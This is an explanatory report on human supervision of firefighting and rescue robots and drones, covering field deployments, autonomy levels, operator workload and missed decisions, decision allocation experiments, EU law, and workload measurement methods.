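# Human oversight of autonomous robots in emergency response and the workload of operators

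## Robots at fires and disasters and the people who supervise them

Fire and rescue services send robots into places that are too dangerous for a crew or that a crew cannot reach in time. Ground robots carry cameras, tools or water cannons into burning and unstable buildings. Drones fly over fires or indoors and send back video and heat images. A person at a safe distance steers or monitors the robot and makes the decisions that the robot cannot make or that the service does not want to leave to it. This oversight fails when the person misses such a decision, which can happen when too much is going on at once or when too little has happened for too long.

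Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, describe the use of a robot at a German chemical plant that fire had damaged in November 2024. Two weeks after the fire, one of the plant's reactors turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. Someone had to open a valve beside the reactor to let in an inert gas, but turning the valve might itself cause an explosion. A task force sent a small tracked robot with an arm. Its operators stood more than 200 metres away and drove it manually through poorly lit, debris-strewn rooms, using three camera views. They took about ten minutes to cover a short distance. The robot had no software that could identify the right reactor or choose the valve. A member of the plant's crisis team guided the operators, confirmed from the camera images that the robot had reached the right reactor, and helped them decide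 which valve to open.

The task force had better software. It had built a box of laser, depth and heat sensors that could map a building and help with driving, but the box needed a Wi-Fi link that nobody could set up over that distance in time, and corrosive air would have damaged it. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think automatic driving to a marked point would have been particularly useful, because everyone already knew where the reactor was. Recognising the valve is harder, because burned and deformed objects rarely appear in the images developers use to train recognition software. The researchers therefore expect such software to perform worse after a fire.

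### Robots in service in 2026

Most robots that put water on a fire are remotely driven water cannons. The Los Angeles City Fire Department (LAFD) introduced the first robotic firefighting vehicle in the United States, the Thermite RS3, in October 2020 and used it on its first day in service. It can deliver 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) a minute, and the operator's controller shows high-definition video (LAFD, 2020). Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* adds that the firefighter controlling it can work from 900 feet (about 270 metres) away using four cameras, including one that points along the nozzle and a thermal camera that helps find victims. In November 2022 the department sent it by remote control into a warehouse whose roof had collapsed, according to LAFD's *Hourslong Fire Suppression Effort Saves Neighboring Businesses*. Richard Diede, the LAFD captain who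 has led its operation, writes in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the robot is most valuable for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive.

The South Korean equivalent gives its driver more help. Hyundai Motor Group's *Robotic Technology for Safety*, the maker's own account, describes four six-wheeled units developed with the National Fire Agency for rescue teams and regional fire services. Radar, laser sensors and cameras detect obstacles and reduce the risk of a collision. Asia Business Daily's *Donation ceremony for unmanned firefighting robots held on the 24th* explains that the operator watches live video and controls both the driving and the firefighting. The robots first went on a real mission on January 30, 2026, at a factory fire in Eumseong. A version that would assess a fire, decide what to extinguish first and put it out by itself is still a plan, according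 to Asia Business Daily's *Scene from Deployment at Eumseong, Chungbuk Factory Fire Included*.

Ukrainian crews also operate their robots remotely, often at the sites of missile and drone strikes. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian firefighting robot helps soldiers for first time* reports that soldiers in Kramatorsk in 2026 found gas canisters at a residential fire and chose to send in a Zmiy robot instead of people. They made that decision before the question of how much the robot could do alone arose.

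Inspection robots carry sensors instead of hoses. The New York City Fire Department first used its four-legged robot at an emergency in April 2023, when a parking garage in Lower Manhattan partly collapsed. The building was still coming down, and FOX 5 NY's *FDNY deploys robotic dog for first time in collapsed garage search* quotes the chief of operations on the decision to pull everyone out. A firefighter then steered the robot from the sidewalk, Newsday reported. The fire department flew three drones and the police flew another inside. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of a briefing a week later, a five-minute police drone flight satisfied responders that nobody was trapped at the rear, and they moved on to other parts of the recovery. Deciding from a video that a space is empty is serious because it ends a search.

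The robot fell over soon after starting across the rubble, according to Harrison Dupré, in *$75,000 FDNY Robodog Goes to Work, Falls Over Almost Immediately*, and the fire commissioner pointed out that its main job is hazardous materials, not collapses. It did better at a steam leak near Grand Central Station, where it got close enough to help responders find the exact source. McNabb (2026), in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*, describes a deployment that uses several people for one robot: an operator, an assistant, a data specialist and an officer who interprets the data for the incident commander, who runs the whole response. Mike Leo, who runs the programme, told the same conference that many robots are still difficult to operate in demanding environments. His department has been building its programme for 14 years, according to Firehouse's *Fire Departments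 Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026).

Drones do more of their own flying. In a "drone as first responder" program, an agency stations drones around its area in advance and sends one to a call, often ahead of the crew. MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023) describes the idea as a police one, but fire departments have adopted it too, including those in Gastonia and Springfield, whose officers spoke on the panel covered in Zoldi's *Drone as First Responder Lessons Learned*. New York already flies drones at every fire big enough for a second alarm, which brings extra crews. In 2025 a deputy mayor said the city was preparing to put drones on firehouse roofs that would launch automatically on an emergency call and send pictures to commanders still on the road. International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology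 for emergency response in New York City* describes automation of the launch and the trip, so commanders would still have to interpret the pictures themselves.

One person might plausibly supervise a team of drones that maps wildfires, but this is the least settled of these uses. Baydemir (2026), in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures*, reviews the field and proposes that operators keep control of the mission's purpose, the approval of actions, overrides and safety. The machines would handle perception and local route planning, and report exceptions. A Caltech team developing a platform to combine wildfire data and suggest a response was still gathering firefighters' advice in July 2026, according to Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026). *The State of the Art in Ground Robotic Complexes*, a 2025 review, lists swarms of ground robots as a subject for future research.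 So one-to-many supervision is likely to be found mainly in trials and simulations, while most fireground robots still have a driver.

### From hand control to full autonomy

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly from a distance. In supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while the robot carries out the task. At full autonomy, the robot completes the task with nobody watching. These modes are ranges on a scale, and a single robot can use several at once. For example, it may avoid obstacles by itself while a person aims its water cannon. In variable autonomy, control can pass between operator and robot during a mission.

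Supervisory control has two forms, which differ in whether the robot acts if its supervisor does nothing. A robot with a human in the loop, in the strict sense, waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a robot with a human on the loop acts unless the person watching it intervenes. "Human in the loop" is also commonly used for any arrangement with a human supervisor, so a fire service that sees the phrase in a brochure should ask the maker which sense it intends.

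Suppose one operator in a vehicle is supervising four drones at a wildfire. The drones follow the edge of the fire, and their software marks possible spot fires, which are new fires that start where embers land ahead of the main front. One drone then detects a warm patch behind a crew's position, off the drone's planned route.

| Arrangement | What the drone does | What the operator does | If the operator is busy elsewhere |
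|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Follows the control stick | Flies to the patch and looks | The drone hovers, and mapping stops |
| Supervisory control, human in the loop | Proposes a detour | Approves or refuses it | The drone waits, and nobody checks the patch |
| Supervisory control, human on the loop | Announces a detour and goes | Stops it if another task matters more | The drone goes, and leaves a gap in the map |
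| Full autonomy | Decides, looks and updates the map | Receives the map | Nothing changes, and nobody catches an error |

It is unclear how far software could take over the judgements themselves, and the best recent evidence comes from a simulation. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put five AI models in charge of simulated four-legged robots in burning houses, where the fire kept spreading while the models chose their actions. Fifteen people did the same job for comparison. Using only camera images to control a single robot, people scored 25.7% on a measure of property saved, and the best model scored 15.7%. In the harder task, with four robots and civilians to rescue, three human teams of four averaged 42.3%, and the best model scored 31.6%.

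That same model, GPT-6.1 Terra, evacuated more civilians than the human teams did (66.7% against 58.3%) but preserved less of the civilians' health overall. The gap is a reason to keep people responsible for priorities for now. It would be unwise to base a ten-year plan on it, because the human sample was tiny, the strongest models of late 2026 were not tested, and no physical robot took part.

### Workload, awareness and missed decisions

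Workload is the share of a person's limited mental and physical capacity that the work demands at a given time. It depends on the person and the moment as well as the number of robots. Four drones on a steady route over a slow fire may take up little of the wildfire operator's capacity, but the same four can take up all of it ten minutes later.

An operator is overloaded when there is too much to attend to in time. Suppose the wind shifts during a fire. One drone detects a spot fire, another loses its video, a third runs low on battery, and the incident commander radios to ask whether the north road is still open. The operator could handle any one of these problems, but has to take them in turn while the fire keeps moving.

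Underload is the opposite, a level of demand so low that the operator's attention drifts and responses slow. At three in the morning, the same operator has been watching an unchanged fire edge for two hours, and the drones have needed no intervention. When a faint warm patch appears on one of four screens, the operator has plenty of time to deal with it but may notice it late.

Both conditions damage situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For the warm patch, the operator first has to see it and know where it is. The operator then has to understand that it lies behind the crew, so the fire may have crossed the line they are holding. Finally, the operator has to predict that the fire could reach the crew's way out before they do. An operator can see the patch without understanding or predicting the danger, and a display that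 shows every drone's position accurately does not guarantee either.

A missed decision is a choice that needed a person but was made too late, made by default, or never made. An operator who confirms the spot fire after it has reached the road has decided too late. If a drone on the loop turns for home with a low battery when the operator would have kept it over the road for two more minutes, the choice was made by default. If the warm patch scrolls off the screen unseen, no decision was made. An operator who studies the patch and mistakes it for a sun-heated rock has made a different kind of error, which a lighter workload might not have prevented.

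### How emergencies differ from factories and control rooms

Much of what researchers know about supervising automation comes from settings with fixed equipment, dependable links and a familiar layout. A fire offers few of these. Radio is the clearest example. At the German plant, the task force had planned to fly a drone indoors to give the robot's operators a second view, but had to abort the flight because the signal did not penetrate the building well enough. Hyundai Motor Group gives its robot's radio range as more than 5 kilometres without obstacles, but the underground result it cites is smooth control on a first basement level 130 metres away. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's first ground-based firefighting robot approved for use in the Armed Forces* gives the robot's range as 2 kilometres in open terrain and 400 metres in rough terrain. Bychenko, Pustovit and colleagues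 (2026) compared ten models in *Analysis of technical specifications of firefighting unmanned ground vehicles* and counted poor adaptation to electronic jamming among the main obstacles to wider use. In *FDNY*, Leo adds radio interference, wind around tall buildings and crowded airspace as problems in cities. An operator who loses the link cannot approve or veto anything, so a service has to decide in advance what the robot will do when that happens.

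Smoke obscures the operator's view even when the communication link works. Firefighters in a smoke-filled building may see less than a metre ahead, which is why the Korean robot carries infrared cameras. But Baydemir notes that heat sensors can register hot surfaces as fire, and that a fire's surroundings sometimes give off such a similar signal that the contrast disappears. Someone has to resolve these cases, which adds to the operator's work when visibility is worst.

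The ground is unfamiliar too, and often no longer matches any plan. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) reports that debris stopped ground robots from advancing in a collapsed building in Cologne in 2009. It also says that robots tested in ideal surroundings are rarely used in real operations. During a prototype test in an underground garage, the Korean robot's hose caught between the wheels of a parked car and damaged a valve, and the designers had to rethink how the robot carried the hose. An operator watching a forward camera might well not notice such a problem in time.

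Supervisors of emergency robots also work under high stakes and time pressure. A factory supervisor who is unsure can often stop the line and call an engineer, but nobody can pause a fire, and waiting for certainty can lead to the loss of property or lives. Acting early can also do harm if it means calling off a search or sending a crew down the wrong road.

The operator's workload is also uneven. At a fire under a Los Angeles freeway in November 2023, conditions kept the RS3 out for several hours while firefighters used hand-held hoses, according to Howe & Howe's *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023). Once access was possible, the robot's crew had to enter, judge the conditions and put out the remaining flare-ups so that excavation could begin. In Eumseong, commanders called for the robots three hours into the fire, when heat and smoke were still intense.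 A wildfire operator on a night shift can watch unchanged thermal images for two hours, then receive reports from all four drones within a minute when the wind shifts.

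## Deciding which choices the robots leave to a person

Before a fire, the fire service has to settle which decisions its robots make by themselves, which they refer to a person, and what they do if nobody replies. If the wind shifts and four drones report within a minute, the number of reports that need an answer depends on these choices. Robots that refer too few decisions can make a serious mistake before anyone looks, while referring too many makes urgent questions wait behind trivial ones.

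### Listing the decisions in a mission

A service can start by listing every point in a mission, from launch to return, at which the robot could do more than one thing. It can then sort the list by asking how much harm a wrong choice would do, whether anyone could undo it, how much time there is to decide, and who has the information to choose well. For the wildfire operator with four drones, the answers might look like this.

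| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Time to decide | Who has the information | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve to avoid a mast | A lost drone, perhaps an injury | No | Under a second | The drone | The drone acts alone |
| Leave the route to check a warm patch | A gap in the map | Yes, by flying back | About a minute | The drone has the image; the operator knows where the crew is | The drone goes unless the operator stops it |
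| Fly home on a low battery | A lost drone, or no view of the road | Partly | A few minutes | The drone has the charge level; the operator knows who is on the road | The drone goes at a preset limit, which the operator can extend |
| Warn a crew about a spot fire | A crew cut off, or pulled back for nothing | Not if the fire reaches them | A few minutes | The operator and the crew | The operator confirms the fire and warns them |
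| Call off the search of a house | A person left behind | Rarely | Usually several minutes | The search team and the incident commander | The commander decides |

Some high-stakes choices happen too fast for a person to make on the spot. A collision can injure someone, but nobody can approve each turn in time to prevent one, so people have to set minimum distances and no-fly areas in advance. A detour to check a warm patch does little harm if it finds nothing, and the drone can fly back, so waiting for approval is probably the bigger risk.

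The operator is also not always the right person to ask. At the German chemical plant, a member of the crisis team helped identify the reactor and choose the valve. If a robot had sent those decisions to its operators alone, they would have had to pass them on or guess. The list should therefore name a role for each decision, such as the operator or the incident commander, instead of just "a human".

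Each decision that a robot refers to an operator also needs a time limit and a default action. If the operator does not answer the low-battery message, the drone will still do something, even if it only hovers until it falls. Whoever wrote the software decides what that is unless the service has chosen a default.

### Automating the stages of a decision separately

A single entry on the list can involve several kinds of work. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a now-classic model of automation that divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. With the warm patch, the drone's heat camera scans the ground, software marks the patch as a possible spot fire, someone chooses whether to make a detour, and the drone flies there. A service could automate every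 other stage and leave the choice about the detour to a person.

Gathering information is usually the easiest stage to hand over, because a machine can watch four cameras all night and an unnecessary picture does little harm. Analysis is riskier than it looks. Software that marks every sun-heated rock will overwhelm the operator, but a strict filter can leave patches unmarked and so take decisions about them away from the operator without anyone having planned it.

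People usually add most when choosing what to do, because the choice depends on priorities and on facts that the robot's sensors do not pick up, such as a radio message about a missing child. The robot is often better suited to carrying out the choice. In *I call shotgun!*, a study of more than 100 novices who used a real robot for a search task, performance was best when the robot drove and the person concentrated on the search, giving only occasional directions.

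*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a firefighting system that divides the work in a similar way. The robot proposes an intermediate destination, explains the proposal and drives there by itself. This is meant to spare the operator from driving by camera in poor visibility while still letting them challenge the route.

### Meaningful human control

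An operator who approves forty requests an hour without looking at them is in the loop but lacks what researchers call "meaningful human control". *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) bases this control on two conditions. The system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person who designs or works with the system has to understand what it can do, what effects it has and what that means morally. It is fair to hold someone responsible for the result only if both conditions are met.

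Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in a simulated pandemic, in which participants played a doctor with too few hospital beds. The researchers assessed whether participants felt in control, whether the team's decisions followed official guidelines, and whether those decisions fitted the participants' own values. Participants felt more engaged, had more control and kept closer to ethical guidelines when the software only advised them or handled only the patients they assigned to it. When the software sorted every patient by itself, participants did worse on these measures but felt less moral strain.

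That result favours involving people, but Van den Bosch and colleagues warn against having them approve everything. When time is short, the work can overload them and they lose control anyway. The researchers also point out that people can exercise some control beforehand by defining when and how the machine may act. This is the only control left when a robot loses its signal in a basement.

People may also feel less responsible for consequences they do not see. In a triage simulation by Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, health professionals felt in control when the consequences of decisions appeared quickly. They felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later. A wildfire operator may face a similar delay, because an unchecked warm patch can take an hour to become a fire.

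A good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control, since the result may have been luck. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, discussed this problem with a focus group of five experts. They then proposed running the human-robot team through a simulation, measuring what the person understood, and interviewing them about the reasons for the results. A fire service could run a similar test in an exercise before buying a robot.

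### A firefighting experiment on who should decide

The 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues is the closest test of these ideas in firefighting. Its 72 participants each worked with two simulated robots in burning office buildings, shown as a flat grid on a laptop. The researchers modelled the task on how the Rotterdam Fire Brigade works with its own firefighting robot. Each building had 14 offices with fires and victims. A task lasted at most 15 minutes, representing the 150 minutes before the building would collapse.

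Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether the robot should keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to put out the fire or evacuate first when the robot found a mildly injured person in a burning office
- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire
- whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person

The robot scored each situation for moral sensitivity, meaning roughly how far people's welfare, rights and values were at stake. To build the scoring formulas, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which facts mattered most in each kind of decision. Then 54 people rated descriptions of such situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive) and explained which changes would alter their ratings. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the answers for each kind of decision. This is the formula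 for sending firefighters in to rescue someone:

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the score and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if far from it.

Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is close to the source. The score is 6.47 − (0.050 × 40) − 0 − 0.48 = 3.99. A robot refers the decision to a person if the score is above a limit set by its designers. The same 54 people had rated how comfortable they would be with a robot deciding, and on average they became uncomfortable at a score of about 4.2. The researchers set one robot's limit below that point, at 3.5, and the other's above it, at 5.0. At 3.99, the robot with the lower limit refers the rescue to the participant,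 while the more autonomous robot decides by itself. If nothing else changes, it keeps the decision until fewer than 20 minutes remain.

That example should worry a fire service, because the decision is whether to send people into a burning building. The formula reproduces average opinion about how sensitive a situation is and does not measure danger. The score even falls slightly when a victim is close to the fire. The formula can also give scores outside the scale for situations far from those people rated, such as −1.03 with 150 minutes left, a high temperature and a distant victim. A service could use such a score to sort routine cases, but it would be safer to keep a short list of decisions that go to a person whatever the score.

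Because their thresholds differed, the less autonomous robot passed 70.62% of decisions to people and the more autonomous one passed 18.58%. Participants could take any decision back or return it to the robot, yet only 52.78% noticed the difference between the two robots. A supervisor can apparently fail to notice that a robot is making most of the decisions in a mission, at least in a short task with an unfamiliar robot.

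Participants placed more moral trust in the less autonomous robot and agreed more with how it divided the decisions. Their trust in its competence did not differ significantly. Verhagen and colleagues also scored meaningful human control by taking each participant's weakest result on five measures. The average score was 50.58% with the less autonomous robot and 46.90% with the other, a statistically significant but small difference. The researchers conclude that people prefer to be more involved. Among participants who noticed a difference between the robots, 57.89% preferred the less autonomous one, but they made up only 22 of all 72 participants.

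The stronger argument for referring decisions to a person is that participants often didn't step in when it was left to them. With the more autonomous robot, the researchers thought people should take back decisions that scored 4.2 or higher, but participants took back only 26.99% of them on average. If a decision needs a person, the robot should refer it and wait, or follow a default that a person has already approved.

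Explanations helped a little. One group saw only the score and the basic facts, another also saw how much each fact had added to the score, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. People who saw the consequences took back more decisions, and with the more autonomous robot this difference grew once the score rose above 4.1. However, the overall link between explanation and behaviour was weak, and the explanations did not change trust or the combined control score. The researchers had also written the consequences by hand for tasks they had designed, but a robot at a real fire would have to work them out itself. In the triage study by van der Waa and colleagues, health professionals hardly used explanations while working, possibly because they were short of time or trusted the software too much, though they called the explanations useful afterwards.

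The participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts. Of the 72, 68 were under 35 and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they do not represent experienced fire officers well. The simulation also limited the consequences of bad decisions, since firefighters turned back when a participant sent them into excessive danger. Most participants rescued everyone with either robot, which means the experiment cannot show which arrangement saves more lives. It also did not test workload as an outcome, so it does not show how the extra referrals affect the operator's workload.

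### What referrals cost in attention and time

The same data contain some hints of a drawback. One of the five control measures was based on participants' answers about time pressure and their ability to keep an overview. It was the weakest measure in 26.03% of cases with the less autonomous robot, compared with 12.16% with the more autonomous one. Verhagen and colleagues think training would help. It might, but each participant in this study supervised only one robot. The wildfire operator has four drones, and a question from one takes attention away from the other three.

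Delegating more routine work might give people time for these questions. *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar idea with 20 military officers and civilian staff at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Participants directed trucks against a forest fire in C3Fire, a firefighting simulation, and could message an automated assistant to ask it to refill the trucks with water. The assistant was actually a researcher in another room. Its capability increased over three ten-minute rounds, from refilling one truck per request to refilling three and asking permission to continue.

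Participants handed over more tasks as the assistant improved, with the median rising from 14 in the first round to 20.5 in the third. The number of messages hardly changed because one message could now cover several tasks. Participants' workload did not fall significantly on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's workload on six scales. All participants used the versions in the same order, so practice may have obscured the effect. Still, the result suggests that a more capable assistant does not automatically free up its supervisor's attention.

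The assistant announced a second fire in a silent chat box, but only 40% of the first ten participants noticed. Those who missed it reported low workload towards the end because they thought the job was nearly done. For the next ten, a researcher told anyone who had not seen the message to check the chat. Once everyone knew about the second fire, reported workload rose steadily during each round and did not differ significantly between versions of the assistant. A low workload rating can therefore mean that somebody has missed a decision, and referring a decision to a person does nothing for safety if they never see it.

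*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with real robots. It covers 16 search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots explored tunnels and caves for the US defence research agency DARPA. In four of the missions, which were hour-long cave runs from earlier work, operators drove the robots directly for only 3.6% of the time. This made the researchers wonder how much the operator was needed.

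They then ran 12 half-hour missions at a test site in Brisbane. Two expert operators each supervised three or four ground robots looking for 16 hidden objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin representing a survivor. In six missions, the operator could redirect or drive the robots at any time. In the other six, the robots chose where to go and the operator could not intervene, although safety staff followed them with an emergency stop.

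| | Operator could direct the robots | Robots chose where to go |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to reporting | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |

The human-directed teams found more objects, but most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which they found 14 and the robots on their own found seven. The robots on their own got stuck in an area behind a narrow gap. In the matching mission, the operator got the robots past it. The totals were close in the other pairs. So the operator helped most when something unusual happened, and much less when the robots were already doing well.

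Being able to direct the robots also took more of the operators' attention. Both operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they had this option, even though they drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. They were also slower to look at what the robots had found. In one mission, a robot detected the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator did not open the image until almost 11 minutes in and reported the find after almost 14. When the robots explored the same course alone, detection took more than four minutes, but the operator reported the find before the eight-minute mark.

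These delays are only a rough measure of the effect of leaving choices to a person. The competition did not reward operators for confirming each object quickly. Each operator also did the human-directed mission first, so by the second mission they had already seen the objects on that course, which may have made the images quicker to check. Both operators had about 100 runs' experience each, so their results are weak evidence of how a firefighter who uses the system a few times a year would perform.

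In all 12 missions the operator had to confirm every object, because the recognition software gave many false alarms, so no mission was fully autonomous. Robinson and colleagues therefore tested how much it helps to let a person direct the robots' movements when that person is already checking their findings. Their results support leaving routine exploration to the robots, having a stuck robot signal for help, and protecting the operator's time for checking possible survivors. After watching the robots work alone, the operators also said they would intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over had made robots roll over and damaged them.

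### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it does not directly cover most firefighting robots. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article lists decisions that a robot must leave to a person.

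Ground robots would mostly enter the high-risk class through the law on machinery, and in 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act treats that law. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force moved the Machinery Regulation to a section of the Act's Annex I where fewer of its duties apply. Aviation law, which covers drones, was already in that section. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery. Those duties include Article 14.

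The rules differ for software that decides where help goes. Annex III of the Act lists AI that dispatches emergency services, sets priorities among calls or triages emergency patients. A program that chose which of two fires gets the only available drone would probably count, even if the drone itself did not. The high-risk duties for listed systems begin on 2 December 2027. Orrick adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. This later deadline is relevant to most fire services because they are public authorities.

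The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has a narrower rule. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must let a supervisor receive information from it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor can therefore intervene in an emergency, but the rule does not require the machine to wait for approval before it acts.

People disagree about whether the change weakens protection. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that the amended rules are meant to maintain an equivalent level of health and safety. The digital-rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the change a "dangerous carve-out" for industrial AI. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt an act clarifying the rules. A service buying a robot before then should specify in the contract which decisions the robot refers to a person, the time limits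 and the defaults, because the law will not specify them.

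## Measuring the operator's workload and missed decisions

Once a fire service has decided which choices its robots refer to a person, it has to find out whether that person can keep up. It can measure the operator's workload or count the decisions the operator misses. Most researchers measure workload because it is easier, although missed decisions are what put people in danger. Teams usually start with questionnaires, which cost almost nothing, and try sensors later.

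### Asking the operator

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published NASA-TLX in 1988, and it is still the usual first choice. After a mission, the operator rates it on six scales, typically from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher rating always means a heavier load. In the full version, the operator also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked. The wildfire operator's result after the wind shift might look like this.

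| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,110 |

The weighted score is 1,110 ÷ 15 = 74. Many teams skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 57 here. Either method is acceptable, but a service can't compare scores from one with scores from the other.

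NASA-TLX detects large differences between jobs. ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, runs a simulation called the Firefighter Robot Game, in which a person and a robot have ten minutes to put out as many tree fires as possible while the person also keeps a leaking water tank full. In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues had 26 people play it under four arrangements. The median score was 40 when the robot always drove itself, 71 when the person always drove, 61 when control switched at random, and 65 when software switched control based on its estimate of how well the team was doing. Only the score with the robot always driving itself differed significantly from the others.

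The score also comes only after the mission, and it does not show whether the workload was steady or concentrated in two minutes. People can't report work they didn't notice, such as the second fire in the chat-box experiment.

Asking operators a single question during the mission gives a quicker answer. One common version, Instantaneous Self Assessment, has five options ranging from under-used to excessively loaded. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, Singh, Chanel and Roy (2021) used it with 14 people who flew a simulated aircraft while answering requests from three search drones. They took six seconds on average to answer the workload question and gave higher ratings after the harder missions. However, they answered it during breaks, when they had nothing else to do.

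Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, had operators rate their workload as they worked in a military field exercise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter said the operator's name and a word such as "cognitive", and the operator replied with a number from 1 to 7. This is practical over a radio, but it can miss a three-minute overload between questions. Asking more often would add to the workload, so a service should also record questions that go unanswered.

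In *Fusing Wearable and Environmental Sensors for Context-Aware Firefighter Wellbeing Monitoring* (Appelle, Stach and colleagues, 2026), 28 firefighters rated how well they felt during live-fire training. Vital signs did not fully explain the ratings, and differences between individuals accounted for most of the variation. The researchers note that firefighters may under-report fatigue because colleagues can see it as weakness. Wellbeing and workload are different, but the same reluctance could also affect workload ratings. Because individuals differ, it is safer to compare an operator's ratings with that person's earlier ones than with a colleague's.

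### Giving the operator a second task

A secondary task measures an operator's spare capacity. The operator does a small extra job, such as remembering a code, whenever the main job allows. If performance on the extra job drops while performance on the main job stays steady, the operator is running out of spare capacity. The service can then learn this before anything important goes wrong.

The choice of secondary task can affect how much workload a test detects. *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation* (2021) combined remote control of a robot with a memory task in which participants entered sequences of commands. The researchers presented each task by sight or by sound, and counted correct sequences and wrong inputs. They based the design on the theory that two tasks compete more when they use the same sense. If the theory is right, a spoken memory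 task could underestimate the load on someone struggling to follow four video feeds.

Singh and colleagues gave their participants a secondary task of remembering radio channels for the drones and typing them in. Scores on it fell when the mission became harder. Thick gloves would spoil any task that needs a keypad, but a fire service may not need to invent a task, because its operators already answer routine radio calls. Measuring how long they take to answer adds no work during a real fire, though pump noise can also delay their replies.

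### Heart, eyes and brain

Body signals could be used to measure workload continuously without asking the operator questions. Heart rate is the simplest, and researchers often combine it with heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats. In the study by Singh and colleagues, heart rate rose and variability fell during the harder missions, the usual pattern under higher workload.

In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) recorded 18 engineering students over 72 missions of the Firefighter Robot Game, in which the robot could switch between driving itself and manual control every ten seconds. Heart rate variability was higher in missions that participants rated as more demanding and lower in missions where they put out more fires. The researchers suggest that participants who scored badly may have disengaged from the task, while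 those who did well were working hard. Software that treats low variability as a sign of trouble could therefore flag the operators who are performing best.

Appelle and colleagues cite earlier findings that a working firefighter's heart rate reflects heat strain more than the intensity of the work, so they put temperature sensors inside and outside the protective suits. Their armbands fitted under the gear, but the team had to exclude two of the 28 firefighters because both the body- and skin-temperature readings were missing. Heat affects heart rate much less for an operator in a vehicle 200 metres from the fire than for one who has just carried a robot up a stairwell.

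Heart signals also have to be compared with each operator's own baseline, which researchers usually record during a minute of rest. Angelotti and colleagues found that one person's resting heart rate variability could differ as much as eightfold between missions. If the baseline is faulty, subtracting it can make a calm operator look stressed.

Eye trackers show where an operator is looking within a fraction of a second. In the low-scoring missions of the first game study, participants kept looking at the water tank when they should have been driving the robot. They also pressed the driving keys more while the robot was driving itself. Chanel and colleagues interpret this as participants losing track of whether they or the robot had control. This finding is more useful than a workload score because a designer can address the problem.

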